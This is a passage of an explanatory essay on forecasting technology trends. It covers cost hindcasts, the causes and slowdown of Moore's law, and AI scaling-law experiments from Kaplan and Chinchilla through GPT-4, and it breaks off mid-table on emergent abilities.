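The value 0.63 was chosen to match the average size of the errors, so the agreement in size is not independent evidence. A single value also fit the errors at twenty different horizons, which is more impressive. But estimates from the individual technologies average only about 0.25, so the higher value may be compensating for something the model omits.

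The table applies both formulas to a technology with K = 0.15, ten years of past changes (m = 10) and a drift of −0.10. Farmer and Lafond estimated these values of K and the drift for solar modules.

| Years ahead | Median forecast, as a share of today's cost | One-standard-deviation error, independent shocks | One-standard-deviation error, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | factor of 1.2 | factor of 1.2 |
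| 5 | 61% | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.7 |
| 10 | 37% | factor of 2.0 | factor of 2.4 |
| 20 | 14% | factor of 3.2 | factor of 4.7 |

If the shocks are independent, about two thirds of outcomes after 20 years should lie between 4% and 43% of today's cost. If they are correlated, with θ at 0.63, the range widens to between 3% and 64%.

Farmer and Lafond also forecast future prices for solar modules, which cost 82 cents per watt in 2013. Based on 33 years of price changes, they expected the price to keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. Their median forecast for 2023 is about 34 cents in 2020 dollars. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, give a typical cost of 26 cents for that year. The two figures may not cover quite the same modules, but the difference is well within one standard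 deviation.

The hindcasts also provide evidence on whether drift stays constant. Forecasts improved as Farmer and Lafond used longer records, up to 16 yearly changes, by about as much as expected if drift and noise are constant. If technologies often changed pace, the older data would have made forecasts worse. But at horizons beyond 11 years, costs tended to fall somewhat more slowly than forecast, though fewer technologies have records long enough to check this.

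Each technology has its own drift, and the rates vary enormously.

| Technology | Drift (μ) | Noise (K) | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 10 months |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 17 months |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 7 years |
| Danish wind turbines | −0.04 | 0.05 | 17 years |
| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | 35 years |

Fast-improving technologies also tend to be more erratic. Across the 53 series, K is about 0.76 higher for each unit increase in the yearly rate of improvement, and this relation accounts for 87% of the variation in K. Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to expect this relation. They suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

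### Wright's law against Moore's law

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) repeated the hindcasts for 51 of these technologies, predicting cost from cumulative production instead of time. In the paper's version of Wright's law, the change in log cost equals a constant, ω, times the change in log cumulative production, plus noise. For solar modules ω is −0.38, so cost falls by 23% each time cumulative production doubles.

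Lafond and colleagues gave Wright's law an advantage in this test by supplying the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have had. Even so, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Production of most of these goods grew at a steady rate, and in that case each law implies the other.

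Other studies disagree about whether experience (Wright's law) or time better predicts costs. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which Wright's law was far superior, and a 2016 study in which costs fell exponentially over time even where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. Baumgärtner and Farmer still regard the question as open.

The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law will matter more when production stops growing at its past rate. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if solar and wind kept expanding at their present rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth must slow before then. Moore's law gives a median cost for solar electricity in 2050 of about $8 per megawatt-hour, while Wright's law gives $12 to $15 with plausible figures for future production.

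### Which technologies are in the data

The studies draw on much the same database, whose compilers chose technologies mainly by whether data were available, and a product that failed early is unlikely to have left a long price series. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, petrol, cane sugar and nuclear electricity. They applied this test to each complete series, including the years their hindcasts would have had to predict. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave out nuclear power, and US experts underestimated its cost by about a factor of three for decades.

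The sample is also narrow. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals and only four are electronic hardware. Many of the chemical series come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so they end just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the price of the industry's main raw material. Longer series produce more forecasts, and the one on American milk supplies about a fifth of the 6,391 total. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they gave each technology equal weight and when they removed half the technologies at random, so their findings do not depend on any single series. But these checks cannot correct a bias that most of the series share.

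Nearly all the series measure cost. A dollar per watt means much the same in 1980 and 2020, whereas a measure of capability depends on which tasks the researcher chooses and how they score them. Even costs can be hard to compare over time, since a 1970 television is a different product from a 1950 one. The hindcasts therefore provide only indirect evidence about capability measures such as METR's time horizon, which would need their own tests.

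### Trends that broke

The official airspeed record rose from 975 km/h in November 1945 to about 3,530 km/h in July 1976, doubling roughly every 17 years. The 1976 record still stands. If the trend had continued, the record would now be about 28,000 km/h, the speed of a satellite in low orbit. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on predictions that AI progress will level off, attributes the end of the trend to the limits of the last type of engine and a lack of economic and political will to develop a faster one.

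Growth in processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, slowed more abruptly. Intel's fastest chip ran at 25 megahertz in 1989 and 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, a doubling about every two years. Beyond that, higher speeds produced more heat than engineers could cheaply remove. If growth had continued at the same rate, clock speed would have reached nearly 2,000 gigahertz by early 2024. Intel's fastest desktop processor at that time reached 6.2 gigahertz.

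Under Farmer and Lafond's model, a failure on this scale is very unlikely. With 15 yearly changes, their estimate of K for transistors, and θ = 0.63, the clock-speed forecast misses by about 2.7 standard deviations, well outside a 95% interval. The model doesn't account for physical limits. Its error ranges reflect the breaks in the 53 cost series, which weren't large or frequent enough to ruin the forecasts as a whole.

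Forecasters can sometimes anticipate a slowdown by splitting a trend into its parts. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, the other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls ever more slowly. They expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually level off near $35. Both parts of solar's cost have fallen by about 12% a year, so the past data show no sign of a similar floor for solar.

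### Forecasts that solar growth would level off

Expecting a trend to break can also lead to large errors. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a chart of solar forecasts from successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*. Year after year, the agency predicted that new installations would soon level off, but they kept growing.

According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, the integrated assessment models that climate researchers use to study energy policy substantially overestimated future renewable costs, while actual costs typically stayed within the 95% intervals of forecasts based on past trends. They compared their own forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 of these models, and 85% of the solar scenarios projected higher costs than their median forecast. Most of the gap came from outdated figures for current costs, not from different assumptions about future progress.

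Extrapolating solar's growth did not work perfectly either. Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, and that at this rate it would supply 20% of the world's primary energy by 2027. The extrapolation implied a share of about 8% in 2024, but the actual share was roughly 3%. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential. Even the International Energy Agency's high-renewables scenario, however, had solar panels supplying only 16% of electricity in 2050. Solar already produced about 7% of the world's electricity by 2024, according to the energy think tank Ember, so it will probably pass 16% long before 2050.

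### Sudden jumps

Technology can also advance faster than past trends predict. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that studies the future of AI, began collecting cases of abrupt technological progress to help judge whether AI might also advance abruptly. The group measures each jump by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports results for 38 trends. Ten events each brought more than a century's worth of progress at once on at least one measure and clearly departed from the earlier trend. For example, the power of explosives per unit of weight had risen about fourfold over a thousand years before the first nuclear weapons multiplied it by about 2,000. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps.

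Large, clear jumps occurred in 32% of the 38 trends. The researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so the share among technologies in general is probably lower. In any one year, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump. Changes of pace were more common, with 15 trends speeding up or slowing down sharply at least once. In 14 of these, a change of pace coincided with a jump.

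Some jumps occurred when a steadily improving technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster year by year after 1903, but they could not set a transatlantic speed record until they had the range to cross the ocean. When Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop transatlantic flight in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. Someone could have predicted this jump from trends in aircraft speed and range, but not from earlier transatlantic speed records.

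The size of a jump also depends on the curve used to describe the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. Grace notes that warship sizes had been growing hyperbolically. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

These findings are compatible with the smoother cost series. Many of the jumps were in a single feature, such as a ship's size or a gun's range, which one ambitious project can increase sharply. An industry's average cost changes more gradually because many producers contribute to it. AI benchmark records may be more prone to jumps than average costs, since a single model can set a record. But the two AI trends in the study, chess performance and image recognition, showed no substantial jump.

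### Forecasts as ranges

Tests on past data have found that a technology's unit cost tends to change at a steady average rate, with a predictable spread of forecast errors, up to about 20 years ahead. This supports forecasting future costs as a probability distribution that is centred on the technology's own past rate and widens further into the future. The pattern is no basis for predicting the rate of a technology that nobody has measured. It also does not cover physical limits or sudden jumps of a kind absent from the cost data, so a forecaster has to estimate their probability separately.

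The width of such a range can depend greatly on K, as METR's time horizon shows. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about 380-fold in five years, faster than any of the 53 costs fell. The series used by Kwa and colleagues covers only about six years, which is too short to estimate K well. If the time horizon followed the same kind of random walk, with m = 6, θ = 0.63 and the noise of transistor costs, the one-standard-deviation range would be about 150-fold to 970-fold. With the noise of DNA sequencing, the cost series closest to it in speed, the range would be about 15-fold to 9,600-fold.

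## Why Moore's law lasted

Hindcasts show that cost trends tend to continue, but they don't explain why. Moore's law is a good case to study because engineers, economists and historians have examined its causes for decades. People use the name for three trends, in the density, speed and cost of transistors, and some have lasted longer than others.

### From five points to a two-year doubling

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, observed that a simple chip costs about the same to make however many components it holds, so adding components lowers the cost of each one. Beyond a certain number, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965.

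According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his trend line through only five data points, from 1959 to 1964. He then extrapolated about twice as many years as his data covered, forecasting 65,000 components for 1975. This is roughly what yearly doubling gives, since a single transistor in 1959 becomes 65,536 after sixteen doublings.

Moore also checked whether engineers could build such a chip. They could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, so 65,000 would fit on a quarter of a square inch. He saw no physical barrier to making nearly every chip work, and wrote that "only the engineering effort is needed". Other engineers could check these conditions before 1975.

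The forecast was close. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings over the ten years instead of the predicted ten, although Tuomi's critique shows that the count depends on which chips one compares.

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore, by then at Intel, split the growth since 1959 into three factors. The table shows each factor and adds the number of doublings it represents.

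| Source of growth | Increase, 1959–1975 | Doublings | Moore's expectation in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 times | 4.3 | Continues at the same rate |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32 times | 5.0 | Continues at the same rate |
| "Cleverness" in circuits and devices | About 100 times | 6.7 | At most another 4 times |

Cleverness mostly meant wasting less of the chip's surface on insulation and wiring, and the best designs already wasted little. The other two factors had produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one about every 21 months. Moore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade. As with the costs of wind power, splitting the trend into its parts revealed a slowdown not yet visible in the total.

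He also expected chips with several million components within ten years. The one-megabit memory chips of the mid-1980s had more than two million, though Intel's leading processor of 1985 had only 275,000 transistors.

### Learning from production

One explanation for such steady progress is that manufacturers learn from experience. As they make more chips, engineers trace the causes of defects and get more out of each machine. Wright's law is the usual description of such learning. As Lafond and colleagues recount, Devendra Sahal was the first to point out, in 1979, that it can produce an exponential in time. Suppose that cost is a power law in cumulative production Q, and that Q grows exponentially at rate g:

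cost = a × Q^(−b)

Q = Q0 × e^(gt)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

cost = a × Q0^(−b) × e^(−bgt)

Cost therefore falls exponentially at the rate bg and halves every ln 2/(bg) years. The general form of Moore's law then results from Wright's law and growing production, and time has no effect of its own.

For example, let b be 0.4, so that cost falls by 24% with each doubling of Q, and let g be 0.5 a year. Cumulative production doubles every 1.4 years, and cost halves every 3.5 years. Now suppose that yearly output stops growing. Past production then equals two years of current output, so the next doubling of Q takes two years, the one after that four, and the next eight. Cost keeps falling but no longer exponentially, even though manufacturers learn as much from each doubling as before.

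In Nagy and colleagues' data, production tends to grow exponentially, and the measured rate at which cost falls is usually very close to the product of b and g. This agreement is only weak evidence for learning, because a power law connects any two exponential trends, even those in AI time horizons and Chinese robot installations.

Causation may even run the other way, with falling costs increasing production. Suppose that cost falls at a rate m for reasons unrelated to production, and that buyers purchase ε% more for each 1% fall in price. Production then grows at the rate εm, and a plot of cost against cumulative production shows a power law with exponent −1/ε, just as under Wright's law, even though no learning has occurred. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but leave it out of their model. For chips, both effects are plausible, since lower prices opened up new uses, from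 pocket calculators to phones, and the extra sales gave manufacturers more practice.

*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, a study of 28 fields of technology, found that Sahal's equation also works with patents or revenue in place of cumulative production, so a good fit cannot show which of the three drives progress. The study examined all three for integrated circuits.

Walden Rhines, a longtime chip-industry executive, makes the much stronger claim that the learning curve doesn't depend on how engineers reduce the cost of a switch, "only that we inevitably do since we always have" (quoted in Bits&Chips). According to Bits&Chips, this implies that even Soviet engineers cut off from the West would have reduced costs exponentially. But "since we always have" describes a trend, and Sahal's derivation doesn't show that production must keep growing.

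### More researchers for each doubling

Another explanation is that the industry kept increasing its research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate that research achieves divided by the number of researchers. If this ratio were constant, as many models of economic growth assume, a fixed number of researchers could keep density growing exponentially.

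In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues take the two-year doubling of transistor counts as given and use it as the measure of output, which grows at a continuous rate of 35% a year. To measure input, they add up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of manufacturing equipment, and divide it by the average income of American men with a college degree. This gives the number of graduates the money could have hired, although some of it paid for equipment. Between 1971 and 2014 this number rose 18-fold while the growth rate of transistor counts stayed about the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or almost 7% a year. On average, each doubling took about 14% more research effort than the one before.

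The estimate depends on which spending is counted. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, the increase was only 8-fold. A broader measure gave a 26-fold increase. Counting only Intel's spending gave a 347-fold increase, but Intel was three years old in 1971 and had 0.4% of the industry's research spending, so that number mostly reflects the growth of one firm.

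Higher spending does not prove that ideas became harder to find. Rival firms may have duplicated each other's work, and some of the money bought improvements that a transistor count leaves out, such as lower power use. Bloom and colleagues note that research productivity would still show a clear decline if research effort had grown at half the rate. The 18-fold rise in effort would be about 4-fold.

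Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper, accepts the data but objects to treating exponential growth as the normal baseline. It argues that after 25 doublings, chips are more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so nobody should be surprised that the next doubling needs more people than the first. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, since they suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

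A simple model shows how much the extra research could have mattered:

growth rate of density = k × S × A^(−β)

Here A is density, S is research effort, k is a constant, and β sets how quickly research gets harder as density rises. The growth rate stays constant only if S grows β times as fast as A. With 18-fold growth in effort and density doubling every two years, β is about 0.19. The table compares actual growth in effort with a case where effort stays at its 1971 level.

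| From 1971 to 2014 | Effort grows 18-fold | Effort stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in density | 3 million times | 1,100 times |
| Number of doublings | 21.5 | 10 |
| Doubling time in 2014 | 2 years | Nearly 8 years |

These results depend on the assumption that density alone makes research harder. If rivalry wasted much of the extra spending, the industry could have kept the same pace with less. But the model shows how smooth exponential growth can hide diminishing returns, because a plot of density against time looks the same whether research effort stayed constant or rose 18-fold.

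### A forecast that became a target

Chip makers also had to coordinate with their suppliers. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, and new materials, test equipment and design software. Different companies make most of these. A supplier has no customers if it is ready two years before the others, and it delays everyone if it is two years late. A shared belief that transistor density will double every two years gives these companies the same date to aim for.

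Lécuyer (2020) argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* that Moore deliberately used his law to drive research, sell chips and compete with other firms. Because Intel depended on other companies for materials and equipment, Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry. They later established national and international technology roadmaps to set the direction and pace of innovation.

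According to *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004), SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers, developed the first semiconductor roadmaps in 1987 after a series of industry workshops. By the end of the 1990s, the industry had an international roadmap that listed the line widths, materials and tools it would need up to 15 years ahead. Its compilers marked a requirement in red when nobody knew how to meet it in mass production, so companies and universities could see where research was needed.

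Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, describes how the law became a self-fulfilling prophecy. If every firm expects its rivals to double density in two years, each has to spend enough to keep up, and together they make the expectation come true. Mollick quotes an earlier complaint that scholars had treated the law as a "natural trajectory" whose causes it was not their job to study. Schaller (2001), in *Technological innovation in the semiconductor industry*, treats the roadmap as only one important part of a broader industrial arrangement with technological, economic and cultural roots.

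The timing supports Schaller's more modest view. Density had been growing exponentially for more than 25 years before the 1987 workshops, so the roadmaps cannot explain how the trend began. They may have helped sustain it once further progress required more firms to coordinate. No comparable industry tried to advance without a roadmap, so historians cannot measure how much difference the roadmaps made.

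The roadmap also contained a target that the industry missed by a wide margin. Its 2001 edition projected processor clock speeds of about 11.5 gigahertz for 2010 and almost 29 gigahertz for 2016, but Intel's desktop processors still ran at less than 4 gigahertz in 2010. The same firms kept increasing density with the same planning process, so agreeing on a target was not enough to achieve it.

### The end of Dennard scaling

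Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Moore noted in 1965 that shrinking a circuit would let it run faster at the same power per unit area. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rules for doing this, which engineers call Dennard scaling. The power a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to:

capacitance × voltage² × frequency

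Suppose a new generation of chips reduces every length to 0.7 times its former value. Each transistor takes up half the area and has 0.7 times the capacitance. If engineers also reduce the voltage by the same factor, each transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast and use half the power. The same area can then hold twice as many transistors without producing more heat.

Voltage could not keep falling. A transistor needs a certain voltage to turn on, and when engineers lower this threshold, more current leaks through while it is off. At room temperature, leakage grows at least tenfold for every tenth of a volt or so that the threshold drops. By the mid-2000s, leakage had become a large part of the power budget, and operating voltages settled near one volt. The table shows what a 0.7-fold shrink does with and without a lower voltage, ignoring leakage.

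| After one generation | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Voltage fixed, speed rises | Voltage and speed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Switching speed | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | Unchanged |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 times | Unchanged | 0.7 times |
| Power per unit area | Unchanged | 2 times | 1.4 times |

At a fixed voltage, continuing the old gains in clock speed would have doubled the heat per unit area with each generation. Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, which helped only programs that could divide their work. Even at a constant clock speed, heat per unit area rises by 40% per generation, so designers also had to leave more of the chip idle at any moment.

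### Density, speed and cost in 2025 and 2026

Clock speed has barely risen in twenty years. Intel's top desktop chip in 2025 peaks at 5.7 gigahertz, slightly below the company's fastest chip of early 2024.

Density is still increasing, but more slowly. Intel planned its 10-nanometre process for about 2016 but did not ship it in large volumes until 2019. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began volume production of its 2-nanometre process in late 2025, two years after the improved version of its 3-nanometre process. TSMC says the new process fits at least 15% more transistors into the same area of a typical chip. At 15% every two years, density would take about ten years to double. Logic circuits still shrink faster than this average, while the memory cells on the same chip hardly shrink.

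Manufacturers can also put more silicon into each product. Nvidia's A100, an AI processor from 2020, has 54 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. The B200, which Nvidia announced in 2024 and sold in large numbers in 2025, has 208 billion on two pieces joined together. The number of transistors per processor therefore nearly quadrupled in four years, in line with Moore's law if it means a doubling every two years. The number on each piece of silicon did not quite double, so Moore's law had slowed to half its old pace when measured by transistors per unit area.

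Cost per transistor is the most disputed of the three. In 2023 Milind Shah of Google presented estimates that it had stopped falling after the 28-nanometre generation of about 2012, while other analysts think it has kept falling slowly. Press reports put the price of a 2-nanometre wafer (the disc of silicon that manufacturers cut into chips) at around $30,000, about 1.5 times the price of a 3-nanometre wafer. With only 15% more transistors per wafer, each transistor would cost about 30% more. This is a rough estimate, because TSMC doesn't publish its prices and new processes usually get cheaper with time. Memory prices rose steeply from late 2025 because AI data centres bought up supply, not because production cost more.

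### What it takes to keep a steady rate

Learning, research and coordination reinforced one another. Sales paid for research, which made chips cheaper and so increased sales, while the roadmap kept suppliers on the same schedule. Each part of this loop needed growing inputs. Research effort grew by almost 7% a year, faster than the world economy, and no industry can increase its share of the economy indefinitely. In the model above, if research effort grew by only 1% a year, density would eventually grow by about 5% a year and double roughly every 13 years. If effort stopped growing, each doubling would take longer than the last, so progress would continue but would no longer be exponential.

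A trend can also end while its inputs are still growing, as growth in clock speed did when chips reached voltage and heat limits. To extend a steady curve, a forecaster therefore needs to know how fast its inputs have grown, who will pay for more of them, and whether a physical limit would make further spending useless. The same questions apply to AI, whose inputs have recently grown far faster than 7% a year.

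## The experiments behind AI scaling laws

Scaling laws are the best-tested part of the case for extrapolating AI progress because, unlike the history of the chip industry, they can be studied through repeated experiments. AI developers train the same kind of model many times with different amounts of computing and data, and scaling laws are the relations they fit to the results.

### How a scaling experiment works

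Developers train a language model to predict text. They split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position the model gives every possible next token a probability. The model's error, or loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If p were always 50%, the loss would be 0.69, and if it were always 10%, the loss would be 2.30. Researchers measure the loss on text that was not used in training, so memorising the training text doesn't lower it.

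A scaling experiment varies the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of training tokens D. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training compute C is roughly 6ND. Researchers train dozens or hundreds of fairly small models with different values of N and D, fit a curve to their final losses, and then check the curve's prediction against the loss of a much larger model. They train the larger model after fitting the curve, so this tests a forecast rather than a hindcast.

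The architecture, the source of the text and the training method stay the same throughout, so the fitted curve describes one training recipe.

### Kaplan, Chinchilla and a corrected fit

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found a power law for each input, provided the other inputs were plentiful:

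loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

loss = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

In the third formula, C is measured in petaflop/s-days, each about 8.6 × 10^19 operations, and the model is the best size for that amount of compute. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The network's shape, such as its depth and width, made little difference. The compute relation held over eight orders of magnitude with no sign of leveling off, though Kaplan and colleagues wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually".

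"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers favoured size in the same way. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer at DeepMind. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of runs, they fixed the compute at nine different levels and varied the size of the model at each level. Small models lacked capacity and large ones saw too little text, so the loss was lowest somewhere in between. The best size grew roughly with the square root of compute. In another analysis,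 they fitted a single formula to all the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. For a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, since shifting compute between parameters and data would not lower it further. When α and β are about equal, ten times the compute should go into a model 3.2 times as large, trained on 3.2 times as many tokens.

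Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement partly on the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. They had also trained mostly small models, many with fewer than 100 million parameters. In 2024, Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and traced it to three other causes: Kaplan's count left out the compute used by the final layer, the learning rate rose too slowly at the start of training for small models, and the optimiser settings did not suit every size. After they corrected these, their results agreed with Hoffmann's, even without a carefully matched schedule. All three errors affected some model sizes more than others, so they changed the slope of the fitted line instead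 of adding noise. Kaplan's curves could therefore fit the data well and still be a poor guide to larger models.

Hoffmann and colleagues inferred from their curves that Gopher's compute would be better used to train a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters on more text. To test this, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of text, and answered 67.6% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla was also trained with a different optimiser and a slightly different mix of text, so the better balance of size and data may not account for the whole gain.

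The published constants in the formula were wrong, although the advice was right. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data for 245 of the runs by reading the position and colour of each point on a chart, then refitted the formula without five outliers.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
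| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 (1,293.23) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected constants imply about 20. The original fitting program averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them, so it stopped before reaching the best fit. It also produced implausibly narrow confidence intervals. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding β to 0.28 in the paper made the fit even worse.

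### What ten times the compute buys

With the corrected constants and Chinchilla's N of 7 × 10^10 and D of 1.4 × 10^12, the formula gives:

1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of compute, increasing N and D by the same factor. Its last column is e^−L, a kind of average (the geometric mean) of the probability the model gives to the correct next token.

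| Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Fall from the row above | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 billion | 0.44 trillion | 2.053 | | 12.8% |
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.080 | 13.9% |
| 10 | 220 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.053 | 14.6% |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.035 | 15.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 | 0.023 | 15.5% |

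Using ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by 2.7%. The next tenfold increase requires ten times as much added compute and lowers the loss by only two thirds as much. The part of the loss above E, the only part training can remove, falls by about a third with each tenfold increase. Unlimited compute would raise the probability in the last column to 16.2%.

These small differences are also hard to estimate. The original constants give Chinchilla a loss of 1.921, so two fits to the same experiments differ by as much as a tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss. At 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute, the original constants give a loss of 1.77, which is below the corrected floor.

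Kaplan's formula has no floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds that nearly all studies that leave out the floor report a compute exponent of about 0.05, as Kaplan did. At that exponent, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 11%. For a model of 700 million parameters trained on 14 billion tokens, well within Kaplan's range, the corrected Chinchilla formula gives a 10% reduction. The two formulas nearly agree where Kaplan had data, but at Chinchilla's scale Kaplan's gives 11% and the corrected Chinchilla formula gives 2.7%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes a scaling law as a "local empirical model" rather than a universal theorem.

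A small fall in loss may still matter in practice. A reduction of 0.053 per token adds up over a long text, raising the probability the model gives to a 1,000-token document by a factor of about 10^23. A forecaster cannot tell from the loss alone whether such a reduction lets the model prove a theorem or only improves its punctuation.

### Forecasts of larger models

The best-known forecast from a scaling law is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Researchers fitted a power law with a floor to smaller models trained in the same way, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any of its results, they forecast the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. The actual loss was very close to the forecast.

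They also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. This time the smaller models had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The researchers excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. For each group, they assumed that the average of −ln(pass rate) would fall as a power law in compute. They registered the forecasts before training ended. OpenAI shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

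Extrapolating the loss over a factor of 10,000 is a demanding test, and the forecasts came before the results. But OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, data or training compute, so nobody outside the company can repeat the work. A company is also more likely to publicise a forecast that succeeds than one that fails.

As in the hindcasts of cost formulas, a close fit does not ensure a good forecast. *Skaling* (2026) compares Hoffmann's formula with a new one on several sets of training runs. On one full set, the formulas had nearly the same R², 0.995 and 0.998, but Hoffmann's errors in predicting the loss of larger models were three times as large as the new one's. Far outside the fitted range, both did about equally badly, with errors three to six times as large as within it.

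Within a known recipe and range of sizes, loss varies regularly with training inputs. This relation has predicted the results of new experiments, and other laboratories have reproduced its general form. Its constants are specific to each recipe, and *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that they also depend on the range of compute and the runs researchers choose to fit.

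### From loss to ability

Users care whether a model can translate a letter or fix a program, not what its loss is. Some researchers concluded that these abilities could improve abruptly as loss falls. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) collected tasks on which smaller models scored near zero or no better than guessing, while models above a certain size did much better. If abilities emerge this way, testing small models doesn't reveal what larger ones will be able to do.

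In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the apparent jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model has to write a number, and each digit has the same independent chance of being right. If only a perfect answer counts, the score is that chance raised to the power of the number of digits.

| Chance that each digit is right | Average wrong digits out of 5 | All 5 digits right | All 20 digits right |
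|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% | 12% |
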